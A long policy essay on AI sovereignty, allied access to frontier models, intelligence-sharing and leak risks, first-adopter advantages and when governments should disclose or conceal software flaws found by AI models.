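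Chinese models carry political risks from both Beijing and Washington. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new models, and Washington could restrict the use of those already published. In July 2026, reports that Washington was considering such restrictions set off a lobbying contest. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral were among the companies that signed a statement defending open models, arguing that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied officials in the opposite direction. Both camps had money at stake, since free models take customers from companies that sell access to closed ones and create demand for companies that sell chips and computing power.

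Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep the weights of open-weight models on their own storage, with enough processors to run them, because a government can block a download site as easily as a paid service. They also advise operators of critical services to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to regularly rehearse switching to an open-weight model. These measures protect a hospital against a sudden cut-off but do less against a long one, because a stored model does not improve while attackers and competitors move on to newer ones. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so attackers can use the same models as the ministries they target.

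Countries can afford the larger items by pooling resources. Under the gigafactory scheme, 18 member states and EuroHPC will jointly buy computing time, and the June package would let governments lend each other spare cloud capacity through a "EuroCloud Federation". Partners need not be neighbours. The Emirates, for example, have financed a supercomputer in India that runs on American chips.

Pooling also requires governments to pay for machines in other countries, and nine EU members have pledged nothing to the gigafactories. The Dutch government wrote in March 2026 that its budget had no room for the commitment, a year after its parliament had demanded a cloud under Dutch control. Partners outside Europe also worry that they could lose their place in American projects by joining one with other allies, if Washington sends the letter that its State Department drafted against "duplicative initiatives".

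Some allies can also bargain with what the United States needs from them, such as ASML's lithography machines and South Korean memory chips. Taiwan has a rule that keeps its newest chip process at home, so American chip designers still depend on the island despite TSMC's factory in Arizona. Woodward and Rogoyski would use such strengths to obtain enforceable guarantees of continued access, together with the right to buy fallback capacity. They also think foreign customers restrain Washington, because American developers earn a growing part of their revenue abroad. The June order showed that the government can override that interest, though it relented within three weeks.

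Such leverage works too slowly to counter a sudden cut-off, so it is more useful for negotiating a contract. Halting ASML's deliveries would also deprive the factories that make Europe's own processors of equipment. Few allies have anything comparable to withhold. Spain and Canada, for example, would have to persuade the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan to take risks on their behalf, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence.

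### What Pax Silica promises

The United States wants to address these dependencies through Pax Silica, a pact it launched in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, counted 25 signatories by August 2026. A separate statement on expanding access to AI had 35 signatories.

The Pax Silica declaration covers the whole chain from minerals to finished computing power. Its signatories commit to strengthening their supply chains and coordinating with "trusted" partners. According to the European Commission's notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the EU committed to work with others "to advance AI and supply chain security".

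The Pax Silica declaration is not law. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that the Commission had confirmed the declaration is a political statement without binding force. The French news site Mediapart, a severe critic of the pact, describes it the same way. A signatory would not break a treaty by ignoring the declaration, and neither would the United States by cutting off another signatory.

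The EU signed on 25 June 2026, while the order against Anthropic's models was still in force, without the guarantee of access to chips and models that its negotiator had requested. It had more success in protecting what Europe sells, through the informal assurances on chip controls that had won France over. Europe's best prospect of hardware came separately, from letters of intent in which AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm offered to supply the gigafactories. The Commission presents these letters as part of its trade agreement with Washington.

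French officials had called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Euronews. *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, infoLibre's Spanish version of a Mediapart article, refers to advanced vassalage. In it, the political scientist Benjamin Bürbaumer argues that the United States wants to secure the whole AI value chain, from raw materials to customers who can pay. He is probably right about the aim, which fits the American policy of exporting complete packages of hardware and models. Vassalage is too strong a word for a declaration that nobody can enforce. The greater danger for Europe is that each purchase makes it more dependent.

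### Is sovereignty a waste of money?

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, argues bluntly against national AI programmes in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026). He imagines a conference at which forty governments each promise a sovereign cloud, a sovereign model and a national champion. They then spend billions duplicating one another's work, in markets too small to support even one such company. By the time they have copied last year's breakthrough, American firms have moved on to the next. He argues that countries should instead specialise, trade with partners they trust and build their own expertise on top of shared technology.

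Helberg's example is 5G, the mobile network standard. The United States had no national champion to make the radio equipment at the core of the network. It bought the equipment from allies and put its effort into the cloud services and software that run over the network.

In *The sane insanity of digital sovereignty*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, Kilcoyne makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that each country's precautions are a reasonable response to real vulnerabilities, but argues that American chip controls, Chinese subsidies, Indian data rules and Europe's separation from American technology together threaten the integrated digital economy from which they all benefit. He notes that supporters of EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure, have demanded that the Commission spend €300 billion on a new technology stack.

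Caffarra, an economist and a leading voice in that campaign, rejects the plan he describes. *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives That Don’t Help Europe* (Caffarra, 2026) calls a complete European replacement "unachievable" and the €300 billion estimate, which it attributes to a Bertelsmann report, too low. She writes that EuroStack wants European companies to supply a larger share of European demand without shutting out American ones. She says the motive is value capture and growth. Nearly 500 companies support her foundation, and many of them would presumably win the extra business. This is an honest case for industrial policy, but it does not show that Europe would be safer.

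*Get over your X*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, makes the security case. It opens with an imagined presidential order of November 2026 that allows Washington to shut off American digital services to foreigners. It argues that Europe should build "just enough" capability in space, chips, cloud computing and AI to escape that kind of pressure, but the phrase leaves open how much is enough. The Commission's estimate that 1 per cent of public services need the strictest protection is more useful because other people can check it.

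The critics and the defenders agree more than their language suggests. The Tony Blair Institute, which warns against treating partners as a threat, considers full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, want policymakers to discuss "partial sovereignty", since every real AI stack mixes domestic and foreign parts. The two sides still disagree about which parts are worth duplicating, a question that the costs help to decide.

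Helberg's argument applies well to national training clusters. Their processors lose value quickly, their models would trail the frontier, and Jahangir cites research that existing European data centres already run well below capacity. But the argument is weak against a fallback that costs tens of millions of dollars. A ministry that keeps an open-weight model ready for use has a backup, like a hospital's diesel generator, and is not competing with OpenAI. By this standard, governments may be buying the wrong things. Infrastructure made up 80 per cent of the new projects that CNAS recorded in the first half of 2026, while data, a cheap layer to control, made up only 5 per cent.

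The 5G comparison also leaves out why allies are worried. The United States could safely buy radio equipment from its allies because none of them could coerce it, but it could coerce a country that buys its frontier models. Helberg's essay, published eleven days after the order that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, does not mention the order. CNAS, which wants other countries to build on American technology, concluded that even America's closest allies would not accept full dependence on it, and urged Washington to make access more predictable. Specialising and trading is the cheaper policy if supplies are reliable. The guarantee the EU requested in June would have cost far less than seven gigafactories.

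## Why do leaks worry allies?

A government that shares a secret with an ally has to trust the ally's staff and computers as well as its intentions. A loyal ally can still employ a spy or neglect to update a server. Fear of leaks can therefore lead a state to withhold AI even from an ally whose intentions it trusts. How much it should fear a leak depends on what would be leaked.

### What can leak

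Stolen model weights do the most lasting damage, because the owner cannot recall the copy and the thief avoids the cost of training. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) examines what AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, should tell one another. Thurnherr warns that leaked weights would help a rival state catch up with the leading companies and make misuse by criminals or terrorists more likely.

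Algorithmic methods let a developer train a better model on the same chips. An engineer can steal them by memorizing them, so the owner may never discover the theft. The thief still needs chips and data, but can apply the methods to every later model.

Raw sensor data, such as satellite images and intercepted signals, reveal the capabilities of the instrument that collected them. An adversary who studies the files can work out what a satellite can and cannot see, and then hide things from it. One leaked batch can make everything the satellite collects afterwards less useful.

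Thurnherr points out that even harmless-looking test results can steer a rival towards research it would not have thought promising. Test methods are riskier, because testers have to coax dangerous behaviour out of a model and a criminal could follow the same steps. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, add that governments using AI in diplomacy and intelligence have strategic reasons to hide how they test it, since a counterpart who knows a system's weaknesses can exploit them. A leak of company secrets would also damage the institute itself, because developers could stop sharing information with it where the law does not compel them to cooperate.

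If a list of unpatched software flaws leaks, its holder can no longer count on using the flaws, and attackers can use them until the software's makers issue patches and customers install them. The harm may be severe, but patches limit how long it lasts.

Access to a running model is the safest thing to share, because the owner keeps the weights and can end the access. But someone who steals an ally's password can misuse the model until the owner notices, and can collect its answers to train an imitation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an American-led project that would build frontier models with allies and offer them this kind of access. As an alternative, Belfield considers transferring the weights to licensed bodies in each country and monitoring them, as inspectors monitor enriched uranium at power stations.

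The June order cut off access to running models, so fear of stolen weights cannot explain it. The alleged jailbreak that Reiners describes concerned what a user could make the model do, and an American user could have done the same.

### How the risk grows with each ally

Suppose that each ally who receives a secret has the same probability p of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all n allies keep the secret that year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 per cent, the chance of a leak is 2 per cent with one ally, about 10 per cent with five and about 48 per cent with 32, the number of countries in NATO.

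An extra ally adds to the risk only if it leaks when none of the others has. With n allies already informed, the probability of that is p(1 − p)^n. Telling one more is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds p(1 − p)^n times the loss a leak would cause. The table assumes a loss of $10 billion. Both that figure and the 2 per cent are invented, and a government would struggle to measure the real values because the most successful spies are never detected.

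| Allies already told | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance of a leak within five years | Expected cost, over a year, of telling one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | $200 million |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | $196 million |
| 5 | 10% | 40% | $181 million |
| 32 | 48% | 96% | $105 million |

The more allies a government tells, the less it expects to lose by telling another, because a secret that many people know may already have leaked. If all allies were equally careful and equally useful, a government would do best to tell either all of them or none. Suppose each ally's help were worth $150 million a year. Telling five would bring in $750 million against an expected loss of $961 million. Telling 32 would roughly break even, bringing in $4.8 billion against an expected loss of $4.76 billion.

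Small clubs make sense because allies differ in how likely they are to leak and in what they can offer. If an ally with a 10 per cent chance of leaking joined five who each had a 2 per cent chance, it would add about $904 million to the expected loss, five times as much as another ally with a 2 per cent chance would. Only some allies have satellites, codebreakers or AI researchers to share in return. A government that starts with its safest and most useful allies may soon reach one whose contribution is worth less than the risk it adds.

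The Dutch intelligence services have made this kind of ranking since 2015. They weigh a foreign service's reliability, its protection of data and the rule of law in its country. DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025) reports that they began to consider Austria high risk after learning that Russia's FSB had infiltrated its intelligence service.

The risk of a leak also depends on how long the secret must be kept. A secret that 32 allies hold is almost certain to leak within five years. At the same yearly rate, a software flaw that its maker will patch within a month has only about a 5 per cent chance of leaking before the patch. A government can reasonably tell many allies about a flaw shortly before the patch, but it should be much more selective about sharing model weights, which must stay secret for longer.

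Leaks can also have a common cause. If all 32 allies used the same software and a flaw in it were the only way in, either all of them would leak or none would, and the chance of a leak would stay at 2 per cent. But common suppliers and closely related models can make systems fail in several allied countries at once, as Pozniak and Sania note. An intruder on a network that allies share may also be able to take everyone's secrets in a single breach, which increases the loss.

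Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, expects rivals to target shared military data where an ally guards it least. If one member improves its defences, an attacker can move on to another, so the weakest member largely determines the risk for the whole group. A small club of similarly careful members is less exposed and can trace a leak to its source more easily, which gives each member a reason to take care.

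### The rules that keep control with the owner

Intelligence agencies have rules that let them share a secret and still control where it goes. Under originator control, the agency that produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. Release markings on the document record that decision. An American report may be marked "REL TO" with a list of countries, or carry a "no foreign" restriction that excludes every foreign country. The third-party rule forbids a recipient to pass the material on to anyone else.

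These rules work only if agencies apply them. about:intel, a European publication on intelligence and surveillance, reports that both Dutch services have structurally failed to set the third-party condition when they send data abroad.

Agencies also prefer to share finished reports instead of raw data. An agency might tell an ally where a missile launcher is without revealing whether the information came from a satellite, a telephone intercept or an informant. The source then stays safe even if the report leaks.

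American law generally treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Sharing it with a British engineer in California can therefore count as exporting it to Britain. Permanent residents are exempt from this rule. The June order went further and covered all foreign nationals.

Such limits are routine to the people who work with them. Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* compares intelligence sharing to networks of pipes with valves that officials open or narrow for particular subjects without cutting the connection. It also describes sharing as a kind of barter, in which each service trades some secrets for others because none can collect everything. This restrains a government that would prefer to tell its allies nothing.

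The Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), the smallest and most trusted intelligence-sharing group, have shared much more than reports. Their cooperation rests on a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States, quoted by Lin-Greenberg, that committed the parties to hand over raw intercepts "continuously, currently, and without request". A technical appendix covered interception equipment and decryption. The members evidently judged that the benefit of raw data exceeded the risk, as one would expect of a few states with similar security practices.

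### Why AI strains the rules

Lin-Greenberg argues that AI needs the material these rules withhold. A program that recognises surface-to-air missile sites has to learn from many images of known sites, and more images generally make it more accurate. Once in service, it needs a steady supply of new images. A finished report that analysts have found a site is of little use for training or running the program. Allies who want to build one together have to exchange far more raw files than before, including technical details that reveal their sensors' strengths and weaknesses.

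Release markings also fit AI badly. A marking applies to a document, but a model trained on documents from six countries retains information from all of them, so it is hard to say which country's restrictions should apply to the model's answers. A country that changes its mind about sharing cannot easily withdraw its contribution unless the model is retrained.

Lin-Greenberg wrote before today's general-purpose AI models, which have already learned from public text and images and need fewer secret examples for training. But in daily use, an analyst who wants a model to find a pattern in intercepted messages still has to give it the messages.

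Countries may withhold intelligence from allies because they fear it will be leaked or misused. During the Vietnam War, American officials hesitated to share intelligence with South Vietnam because they feared that communist sympathisers in its forces would pass it to the enemy. They also worried that sharing it would reveal American plans that conflicted with South Vietnam's priorities. Turkey, a NATO member, may have used intelligence it received for the campaign against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in northern Syria instead. Better security would help prevent leaks, but not misuse by the ally itself.

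Lin-Greenberg suggests a technical remedy, secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties run a calculation on their combined data without seeing one another's inputs. Allies could feed satellite images into a joint system that reports possible targets but hides whose images it used. Hospitals and banks already use the technique to study trends in private records.

Hiding the data only partly solves the problem. If the system reports a well-hidden launcher, every ally learns that somebody has a sensor able to find it. Hiding the data also doesn't guarantee that they are true. Lin-Greenberg warns that an enemy who breaks into one ally's files could plant false images that mislead the systems of all the others.

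### Allies who tell Washington less

The United States also receives other countries' secrets, and some allies have begun to doubt that it can keep them safe. According to Just Security, highly sensitive counterterrorism intelligence from a Middle Eastern partner reached Russian officials at an Oval Office meeting in 2017. In 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had broken department policy by sharing plans for strikes on Yemen in a personal chat on Signal, a messaging app.

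The best-documented case of an ally withholding intelligence from the United States is the Netherlands. In October 2025 the heads of its civilian and military intelligence services gave a joint interview to the newspaper de Volkskrant. "That we sometimes don't tell things anymore, that is true," said Peter Reesink, the military service's director, according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025). His civilian counterpart, Erik Akerboom, said the services now decided case by case what to share and watched for the politicisation of intelligence and human rights violations. Neither would say what they had withheld. Akerboom added that a group of northern European services, including those of Britain, Germany, France and Poland, was exchanging more information, some of it raw data.

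This limited cooperation but did not end it. In April 2026 Reesink said that the Netherlands still had a strong relationship with the United States, though he wanted Europe to rely less on it (Reuters, *Europe should focus on own security as global threats mount*, 2026).

Britain's case is less certain. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on the boats were illegal. The strikes had killed 83 people by then, according to WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025). The prime minister's office declined to comment but did not deny the report, according to Radio Exe's *UK stops some intelligence sharing with US over boat strikes in Caribbean*. In Parallel Parliament's *United States* (2025), a Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, tells the House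 of Lords that the Five Eyes frameworks continue and that the British and American foreign ministers have both dismissed the reports. Britain could have restricted one kind of intelligence without contradicting his answer.

The president of Colombia, a partner outside NATO, publicly ordered law enforcement intelligence to suspend dealings with American security agencies while the strikes continued. President Gustavo Petro's order does not establish how far the agencies complied. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, cited the Dutch, British and Colombian cases in a letter asking the director of national intelligence whether the reports were accurate.

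The United States would have lost much more from Colombia's halt in intelligence sharing than from Britain's. According to The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*, American officials thought losing British information would not seriously undercut their operations, whereas Colombia had supplied about 85 per cent of the actionable intelligence that the American-led task force used.

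Other reports of reduced sharing are weaker. Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026) says only that Canada "may have" stopped or adjusted its sharing on the boats. In January 2026 The i Paper quoted an anonymous NATO source who said that European officials no longer spoke openly to American colleagues, for fear that information would reach President Trump and help him take Greenland. Fakti's *Trump's ambitions for Greenland are causing a rift in NATO* (2026) repeated the story, but no government has publicly confirmed it. Ukrinform's *Danish intelligence names U.S. as potential security threat* (2025) reports that Denmark's military intelligence service named the United States as a potential security threat in a published assessment. The assessment is a statement about trust and does not show that Denmark shares less.

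Most of these allies feared misuse more than leaks. Britain reportedly did not want to be complicit in killings it considered unlawful, and the Dutch directors spoke of politicisation. In this respect Washington's position resembles Turkey's more than South Vietnam's. In similar earlier disputes, Germany and other European states froze some intelligence sharing after they learned of American torture and secret prisoner transfers, according to a separate Just Security analysis, and France curtailed its cooperation over the Iraq war.

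Washington may also be sharing less. In November 2026 an anonymous official from a Five Eyes country said that American officials had shared less over the past year across several platforms, according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth Imposed New Limits on US-Canada Defense Ties*. The report was about a classified Pentagon directive that restricted defence ties with Canada. The Pentagon said the directive did not affect intelligence, and Canada's defence minister told Reuters that he had seen no change in military cooperation, according to Arab News' *Canada defense chief sees no change despite reported US military curbs*.

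The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* (2026) lists the June cut-off of Anthropic's models among the events that created a "climate of distrust" between transatlantic allies. This American measure, which officials defended on security grounds, may therefore have made allies less willing to share information that American security partly depends on.

### Leaks from home

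Critics of secrecy object that the rules often last longer than the danger. Britain and the United States kept the text of their 1946 agreement secret until 2010, almost two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved. Officials have little reason to review old restrictions, because they will take the blame if a release goes wrong and hardly anyone will notice if they keep an outdated secret. AI makes the problem worse because its secrets become outdated quickly. If a determined state can always build last year's model, as Woodward and Rogoyski argue, a rule written to protect a frontier model may soon protect something that anyone can download.

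Secrecy also prevents people from correcting mistakes. Belfield argues that it contributed to the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap" scares, in which Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them, and so encouraged them to build more weapons.

The other objection is that many leaks start with the holder's own people. Belfield recalls that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important spy in the American atomic bomb programme, was a British citizen, which has made his case the standard argument against letting allies in. But several of the other atomic spies were Americans, including Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, and so was the contractor Edward Snowden. The US intelligence director's office has also accused members of Congress of leaking to the press, according to Babel's *US intelligence has reduced data sharing with Congress and federal agencies* (2026). Banco and Landay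 (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, found that sharing with Congress and between federal agencies had slowed and at times stopped.

In AI, private companies hold the most valuable secrets. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee, but Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached it. Stopping a hostile state requires the fourth or fifth level. To reach those, companies would have to vet employees' finances and private lives, work in windowless secure rooms and perhaps hire only citizens. Belfield expects these measures would slow research and drive staff away. Belfield therefore ranks an allied government project as less secure than a purely American one but more secure than leaving the work to companies, as happens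 now.

A company can offset the added risk of sharing its model weights with allies by improving its own security. Suppose that it has a 20 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year without sharing them. If it halved that risk to 10 per cent and then gave the weights to five allies, each with a 2 per cent chance of leaking them, the total risk would be about 19 per cent, slightly lower than before.

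## What does the first adopter gain by secrecy?

The owner of a new AI capability may withhold it even from an ally with perfect security, because of the first-adopter advantage, the military, economic or intelligence gain from using a technology before others do. Better security would ease the owner's fear of leaks, but it would not change the owner's wish to stay ahead.

### What being first brings

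The oldest gain is surprise, since an opponent cannot prepare for a weapon it does not know about. It is also the shortest-lived, because the first use reveals the weapon. The owner of a perishable capability, one that loses its value once others learn of it, such as an unpatched software flaw, has the strongest reason to keep it secret.

An early adopter also learns by using the technology. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), armed forces now test AI-enabled weapons in combat instead of on test ranges, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share what they learn with one another. This suggests that a group of users learns more than one user alone. Using a new system in combat also alerts other countries to it. When drones proved decisive in Ukraine, armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems and drone defences.

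An early adopter can set standards too, as Nvidia did with CUDA. But a standard needs other users, so a government that hides a system gives up this gain.

The fourth gain, time to repair one's own systems, has the best evidence. In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of large American organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these organisations with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and fixed them as quickly as before.

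The effect on attackers is less clear. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Much of the fall therefore reflects a larger total of disclosed flaws. The study doesn't show that attacks became rarer, but it does show that publishing many more flaws did not help attackers. Mosk also warns that Anthropic chose the firms and that the data do not show when users installed the patches. A summary of the study in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* puts the increase in disclosures at only about 40 per cent compared with large firms outside China.

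Allies got part of this benefit without having the model. Their ministries run Microsoft, Apple and Cisco products, and a repaired flaw protects any customer who installs the update. Software that allied countries write for themselves benefited less. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, did move some of their effort to other companies' code, but they had to work with weaker models. Those who had worked only on the favoured firms' products reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

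Secrecy can also help a project survive inside its own government. *Secret Innovation* presents a model in which managers of open institutions reject risky pilot projects because they fear the political consequences of failure. Researchers working in secret can gather evidence that an idea works before a manager has to defend it. This explains why agencies hide early projects, including from allies, but not why they would hide finished ones.

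### Being first or using it widely

Two political scientists disagree about how much being first is worth. In the 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz argues that the advantage depends on how hard the innovation is for others to adopt. Adoption takes money and what Horowitz calls organisational capital, an armed force's ability to change its habits, training and career paths. Rich states can quickly copy an innovation that requires only money, but if it also requires reorganisation, the first adopter may stay ahead for years. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies did more to reorganise around them. Horowitz adds that states unable to adopt an innovation may seek an alliance with one that has.

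Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about economic strength over decades. Electricity and other general-purpose technologies raised productivity only after they had spread through many industries. Ding argues that the countries that gained most had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them, even if the breakthroughs came from elsewhere. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the United States in much of science, but the United States spread mechanical engineering more widely and grew faster.

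Ding and Horowitz can both be right, because they measure different things. A six-month lead can matter in a war or a hacking campaign without measurably affecting thirty years of economic growth. They disagree about what a government loses through secrecy. In Ding's account, a government that restricts a general-purpose model also restricts the firms and workers who would find uses for it. Horowitz's theory makes a lasting lead more plausible, but only where rivals must reorganise to copy the technology.

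A competent security team with a good AI model can start finding software flaws within days, so the first adopter's lead should last about as long as its model stays ahead. Reorganising an army around AI is much harder. An ally that cannot reorganise its army would gain little from access to the model, so the owner would gain little by withholding it.

### How long does the lead last?

A government that withholds a model gains only until others have an equally good one. The best measure of that interval is how long open-weight models take to match the withheld model, since allies and enemies can use them without permission.

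Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists earlier estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the general lead of closed models has changed little in a year, although these estimates use different methods.

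The lead is longer in hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on its cyber index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested older models in the summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests, so the difference between them does not show that the gap has widened again. The open models in AISI's study matched closed ones from before Mythos Preview, and AISI cautioned that its result did not predict how soon open models would make the jump that Mythos Preview made.

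Competitors matched Mythos Preview fairly soon. In late September, about five months after its launch, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview had given defenders a head start and that comparable models "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their estimate is close to Epoch AI's. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had declared the restriction on Mythos Preview pointless in June, about three months too early.

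Benchmark lags can also hide how useful a slightly weaker model is. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that in simulated break-ins run by the evaluation company Vals, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of its objectives and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. An attacker with a fixed budget might well choose the weaker model and try more often.

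All these lags are measured from public release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A producer state whose agencies can use unreleased models therefore has a longer lead than the published lags. The lead may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported estimates that American limits on chip rental and on distillation, training one model on another's answers, could push Chinese models up to nine months behind.

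*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives an equation for how a follower catches up. The follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by learning what the leader already knows. If both do research at a steady pace, the gap settles at the difference between their research speeds, divided by that fraction. For example, if the leader's research gains 2 points a month more than the follower's, and the follower closes a quarter of the gap each month, the gap settles at 8 points. If secrecy halved the fraction to an eighth, the gap would grow to 16. A leader that stopped doing research would lose its lead no matter how well it kept its secrets.

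*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI begins to improve itself very rapidly. A government that believes this would find almost any leak intolerable and tell even close allies very little.

The opposing case is that others can easily catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China, without gaining a lasting lead in capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it, that laboratories cannot stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that a state facing defeat might turn to sabotage. The record so far supports the critics, since in late 2026 the lead still lasts months.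 But a record of steady progress cannot rule out Aschenbrenner's scenario, which depends on progress suddenly becoming much faster.

### When to hide a capability

Keeping a capability secret protects its usefulness in war but gives up its political value in peacetime, because a weapon that nobody knows about cannot frighten an enemy or reassure an ally. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, propose that officials ask how unique the capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. A government should hide a capability that is unique and easy to counter, but it can reveal one that it could replace or that an enemy would struggle to counter.

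In the early 1980s the United States allegedly developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command systems. It did not tell Moscow, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses in those systems fairly easily. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, however, Washington published intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The intercept method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was unlikely to overhaul its communications in response.

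Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, test the argument on American efforts to track Soviet submarines. The United States could follow the submarines very successfully in the 1960s and kept quiet for fear that the Soviets would make them harder to find. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets adapted, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost tracking ability.

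Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a government can also reveal what it can do without revealing how, but warns that a weapon too secret to practise with may fail when someone finally uses it. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, finds that a state in a crisis may reveal a capability as a substitute for military action, to lower the risk in a dangerous standoff, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield.

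These arguments imply that a state that produces AI should advertise its models but hide the software flaws they find. Competitors will match a frontier model within months whatever its owner does, and good test results impress allies as well as enemies. A software flaw, however, becomes worthless once it is patched, and the patch may take only a few hours to write. Anthropic and OpenAI drew this distinction in December 2026, when they jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography but did not name any algorithm.

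Green and Long are mainly concerned with adversaries. In *To Disclose or Deceive?*, Haas and Yarhi-Milo (2021) examine what a state tells an aligned state about its secret plans to use force. The state can collude by bringing its partner into the plan, compartmentalise by sharing only part of the secret or telling only a few people, conceal the plan by saying nothing, or lie. Its choice depends on the damage deception might do and on the partner's intentions and capabilities.

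The cases are the Suez Crisis of 1956, Israel's bombing of Syria's al Kibar reactor in 2007 and Israel's deliberations over whether to attack Iran's nuclear reactor. Suez shows that a state can share a plan with some allies while hiding it from another. Britain planned the attack on Egypt with France and Israel but hid the plan from the United States, which then forced Britain to withdraw by putting pressure on its currency. Britain had misjudged both what the United States wanted and what it could do.

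If a government conceals a flaw from an ally with strong AI researchers, the ally may discover it within weeks and realise that the government had known. Concealment then damages trust and gains little time. A weaker ally is less likely to find out, so hiding the flaw from it is less risky, but such an ally also has the greatest need of a warning.

### Thirty days to patch

Suppose a government discovers a flaw in software that it and an ally both use, and it needs 30 days to patch its own systems. Thirty days is realistic. Mosk cites research in which flaws that attackers were already using stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after the attack was detected.

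If the finder tells its ally at once, the ally avoids 90 units of expected harm. But telling it adds a 6 per cent chance of a leak that would do the finder 1,000 units of harm, an expected loss of 60. Sharing would therefore leave the two countries 30 units better off overall. However, a finder that gives its ally's harm half the weight of its own values the ally's benefit at only 45, so it stays silent. It would share only if it gave the ally's harm more than two-thirds of the weight of its own.

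Both sides would be better off if the ally made a payment worth between 15 and 90 units for the warning. But the ally cannot offer to buy a secret it does not know exists, so the two governments would have to agree on terms before either found anything.

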